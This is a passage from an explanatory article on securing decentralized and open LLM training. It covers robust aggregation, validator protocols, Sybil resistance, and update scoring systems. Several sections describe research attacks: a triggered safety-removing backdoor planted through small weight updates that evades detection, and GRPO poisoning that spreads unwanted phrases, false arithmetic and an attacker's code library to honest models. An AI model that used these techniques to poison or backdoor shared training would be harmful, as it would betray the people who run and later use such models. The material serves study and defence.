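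Robust aggregation also has trouble with honest nodes whose data differ. If nine hospitals treat adults and a tenth treats children, the tenth hospital's update will look like an outlier, and a robust rule may discard information that only that hospital could provide. In 2020, He and colleagues showed that when honest nodes have different data, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid this problem by having every node draw examples from the same public data, which also lets nodes check each other's work by repeating it. Nodes in federated learning can't do this because their data are private, and gradient inversion could expose those data.

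### Sharing the server's job among the nodes

The protocol that Gorbunov and colleagues designed does not need a trusted server. It assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are malicious. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every node computes a gradient on examples chosen by a public random seed, so any other node can repeat the computation.
2. The node cuts its gradient into *n* parts and publishes a hash of each. It then sends one part to each node.
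3. Each node combines the parts it receives by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The nodes jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to test whether each part was combined correctly.
5. The same random number selects a few validators, each of which repeats another node's gradient computation instead of doing its own work for the next step.

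The test in step 4 checks that the clipped pulls add up to zero, as they must if the result is correct. In the earlier example, the correct result of 0.75 gives pulls of 0.25, 0.35, 0.15, 0.25 and −1, which add up to zero. If the node that combined the updates had reported 0.5, the pulls would add up to 1. Real updates contain millions of numbers, so each node publishes only the size of its pull along one random direction. The nodes choose the direction after they have published their hashes, so a cheat cannot design an error that the test would miss.

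A validator that finds a wrong gradient accuses the node that sent it. All the other nodes then repeat the computation and ban whichever of the two was wrong. If a node refuses to send data, nobody can prove it to the others, so the protocol lets any node remove another, but removes both. Each paired removal eliminates at least one malicious node and at most one honest node. If 7 of 16 nodes are malicious, one paired removal leaves at most 6 malicious nodes out of 14, a slightly smaller share.

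The amount of extra data the nodes exchange does not depend on model size. But the checks compare hashes, so a swarm with mixed hardware would need slower, reproducible arithmetic such as RepOps. Gorbunov and colleagues' language-model tests used machines with identical graphics cards.

### What happened when nearly half the nodes attacked

In the main tests, 16 nodes trained an image classifier. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until they were banned. With one validator, a malicious node had about a 3.5% chance per step of being checked by an honest node. The honest nodes usually removed all seven attackers within 150 steps.

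With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from five of the six kinds of attack. Recovering from the other, by Baruch and colleagues, required two validators, which took up an eighth of the swarm's computing power. The older rules failed against most of the attacks, even with the advantage of a trusted server. Without an attack, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by only 0.6%.

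Gorbunov and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have learned the same things from scratch. In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious. Four validators took 100 to 150 steps to expose all of them, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150. This test covered two kinds of attack, each run once. None of the language-model tests included the hardest attack to stop, the one by Baruch and colleagues, because coordinating it between real machines at every step was too slow.

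### Admitting newcomers

Gorbunov and colleagues put newcomers through a trial period to stop banned owners from returning immediately under another name. A new node computes gradients like the others, and validators check them, but the swarm does not use them for training. The node becomes trusted after a set number of its gradients, *T*, have passed. A single missing or wrong gradient leads to a ban. There can never be more than half as many newcomers on trial as trusted nodes, so any others have to wait.

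This makes it hard to support several Sybil identities with one graphics card. Suppose *T* is 10 and an attacker splits a card evenly between two identities, so that each can compute only half of its gradients. The chance that a given identity passes all ten random checks is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The attacker would do better to run one identity honestly, and so ends up with about as many trusted identities as cards.

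The trial can be short. With 64 nodes, four validators and 10% of nodes malicious, a newcomer would need about 178 steps on average to collect ten honest approvals. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a *T* that keeps a banned attacker out for longer than the model takes to recover. The attacker can still return repeatedly by doing honest work each time, and someone who controls about half the computing power can take over the swarm. The admission rule is a heuristic, and the proofs for the rest of the protocol do not cover it.

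### Backdoors after many steps of solo training

To save bandwidth, many newer systems have each node train alone for tens or hundreds of steps and then share only the total change in its weights. This is called a pseudo-gradient:

Δ = θ(start) − θ(end).

Repeating a node's work then takes much more computation, because a validator would have to rerun every one of those steps. An organiser can instead test what the update does to the model. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines two such tests. One measures the updated model's performance on ordinary tasks and rejects updates that lower it. The other sends the model harmful requests and checks for harmful answers.

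Both tests worked against simple attacks on a model's safety training. Tang and colleagues then designed an attack that made the model answer harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger. The malicious participant limited how far the weights moved, which preserved ordinary performance. It also mixed in examples of safe behaviour so that the model would still refuse harmful requests without the trigger. A single participant planted the backdoor in the shared model with an 80% success rate, and the detection rate was 7%. Tang and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

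Robust aggregation may not help much here, because it relies on the size and direction of an update, and this attacker deliberately kept the update small. This attack is also easier than the one that planted a backdoor from a single pipeline stage, because a node with a full copy of the model can train every layer to respond to the trigger.

### How open runs choose which updates to use

Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, lets anyone submit updates and pays for the useful ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its scoring system, Gauntlet. A validator applies a node's update to the current model θ in a small step of size β and measures the change in loss on some text *D*:

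score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*).

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. A harmful update gets a negative score. The scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the nodes it has just tested and uses the rankings to update each node's long-term rating, which is similar to a chess rating.

A node could still submit a copy of another node's update as its own. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own text to train on and compares the update's score on that text with its score on other, random text. An honest update should usually score better on the assigned text, while a copied one should show no consistent difference. The validator keeps a running average, μ, of these comparisons, counting +1 if the update scored better on the assigned text and −1 if it scored worse. The node's final score is μ multiplied by its rating, so a node that only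 copies ends up with a score near zero.

Gauntlet also runs some checks that take less computation. A node must submit on time, use the right format, and send a few of its weights to show that its copy of the model is up to date. Each failure reduces μ by a quarter. The 15 nodes with the highest scores then contribute equally to the model. Before averaging, Gauntlet rescales every update to the same size, so the −50 in the opening example would count for no more than any other update.

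Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The model did about as well on benchmarks as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of malicious nodes. But their controlled tests of the rating included only a node that processed extra data and one that had fallen three steps behind. They did not test the rating against a deliberate attacker, and they acknowledge that one could pass the scoring, or do damage once before losing its place. The validator tested only five nodes per round, so a node could contribute for several rounds between tests.

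Gauntlet still depends on some trust. Several validators help set the payments, but in the 2025 system the one with the largest deposit chose which 15 updates to use.

The same approach has since worked for a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 cards, which are far beyond most volunteers' budgets. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before sharing an update. Repeating one participant's round to check it would take about 20 minutes on similar hardware, whereas computing a loss score takes only a few passes over a small amount of text.

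On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately attracted more participants than it needed, so that it could replace any who left. The rejected updates, nearly a third of the total, include surplus, poor-quality and suspicious ones, so they do not show how many participants were cheating. The finished model's benchmark scores were similar to those of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which is good evidence that an open run can produce a competent model.

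Gauntlet would probably miss a backdoor like the one in *Ghost in the Cloud*, because a loss score only measures performance. An attacker could do the assigned training honestly and add the backdoor as well. The backdoor might not survive the rest of a long run, though, since Tang and colleagues attacked models that already had safety training, not ones still learning from web text.

Psyche, a network developed by Nous Research, takes a different approach. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes "witness" nodes that confirm other nodes' results have arrived. To check whether the results are correct, Psyche's design has two nodes do the same work and compares their updates in three ways:

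- the overlap between the parts of the update that each node chose to send;
- the total difference between their values;
- the number of positions where they differ.

The comparison has to allow for slight differences between the nodes' copies of the model as well as for rounding. Nous Research says the difficulty is setting the tolerance, and calls practical verification "still an open problem". LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, also says in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that the similarity measures are still being explored. Psyche's first large run, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, accepted only approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues.

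### Correct answers with unwanted text attached

Robust aggregation does not apply when nodes share completions for reinforcement learning, and a completion that receives the highest possible score can still teach a model something harmful.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this problem in a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the nodes write a group of completions. A simple program scores each one, typically giving 1 if the final answer is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. If *r*ᵢ is the score of completion *i*, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, its advantage is

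*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ.

Training makes every token in a completion more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group has four completions with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If an attacker wrote the first completion and began it with "All hail to the thief", training reinforces those words as strongly as the correct arithmetic after them. No completion with a negative advantage contains the phrase, so nothing in the group makes it less likely.

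The effect depends on how many completions are poisoned. If a share *p* of the group is poisoned and correct, and everything else scores 0, each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). The total push towards the unwanted text is proportional to

*p* · √((1 − *p*)/*p*) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The attack is strongest when half the completions in a group are poisoned, and it is still 80% as strong when one fifth are. Blagoev and colleagues also put the best share for an attacker at half, and expected the attack to work at one fifth. If every completion in the group were correct, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

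The attacker has the most control when each node chooses its own problems and writes every completion in a group, because it can include wrong answers to make the poisoned completions stand out. In this arrangement, the attack that taught models false arithmetic worked almost as well when the attacker contributed a smaller share of the training data. When all nodes contribute to the same groups, the attack fails if the attacker's share is very small.

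### How far the poison spread

In the main experiments, three honest models and one malicious participant trained together on mathematics or programming problems. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion. Blagoev and colleagues tried to teach the honest models four kinds of behaviour:

| Unwanted behaviour | Result without a defence | Probability check | LLM judge |
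|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant phrase | In nearly all completions after 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claiming that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
| Importing the attacker's code library | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

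Across the experiments, the attacks reached 100% success in as few as 50 rounds. Although the code library spread least, it may be the most dangerous of the four because it could contain ordinary mathematical functions during training, and the attacker could add malicious code after people had started using the model.

Withholding the correct answers from participants did not prevent the attacks, because the attacker could run the model on each problem several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and build a poisoned completion around it.

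### Probability checks and an LLM judge

If all the nodes have the same model, they can test whether it could plausibly have written a completion. The probability check runs the completion through the model once and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. Like the fingerprint checks in Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run, this takes much less computation than generating the text. The check caught the irrelevant phrase because the model would rarely begin an answer that way. But "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", so the check can miss that error. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, whose summary of the research, *Hail to the Thief*, reports that the check caught roughly 20% of the false equations.

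The other defence has a separate language model judge every completion and sets the reward to zero if the judge finds the completion wrong or malicious. This defence also works when the nodes have different models. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, accepted only 3.75% of completions with the irrelevant phrase and 1.54% of those with false equations. It also rejected about a quarter of the correct reference solutions, so honest nodes would often get no reward for good work.

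The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the set-up. When it gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 86% of the completions with the irrelevant phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of them even with reasoning, often because it focused on the mathematics and ignored the phrase. Using the models in training as judges also worked badly. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, for example by adding text that told it to approve the answer, and Blagoev and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

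Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers, because they were correct and came from the right model. The attacker got them by asking the shared model the same question 80 times and submitting the longest correct answer. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task, since long answers are sometimes necessary.

They also suggest combining reproducible arithmetic with published random seeds, so that any node could regenerate a completion exactly. This should catch the false equations, because an honest run with the same seed would give different text. It would prevent the long answers only if the network assigned the seeds, because an attacker who could choose them could try 80 and submit the longest result.
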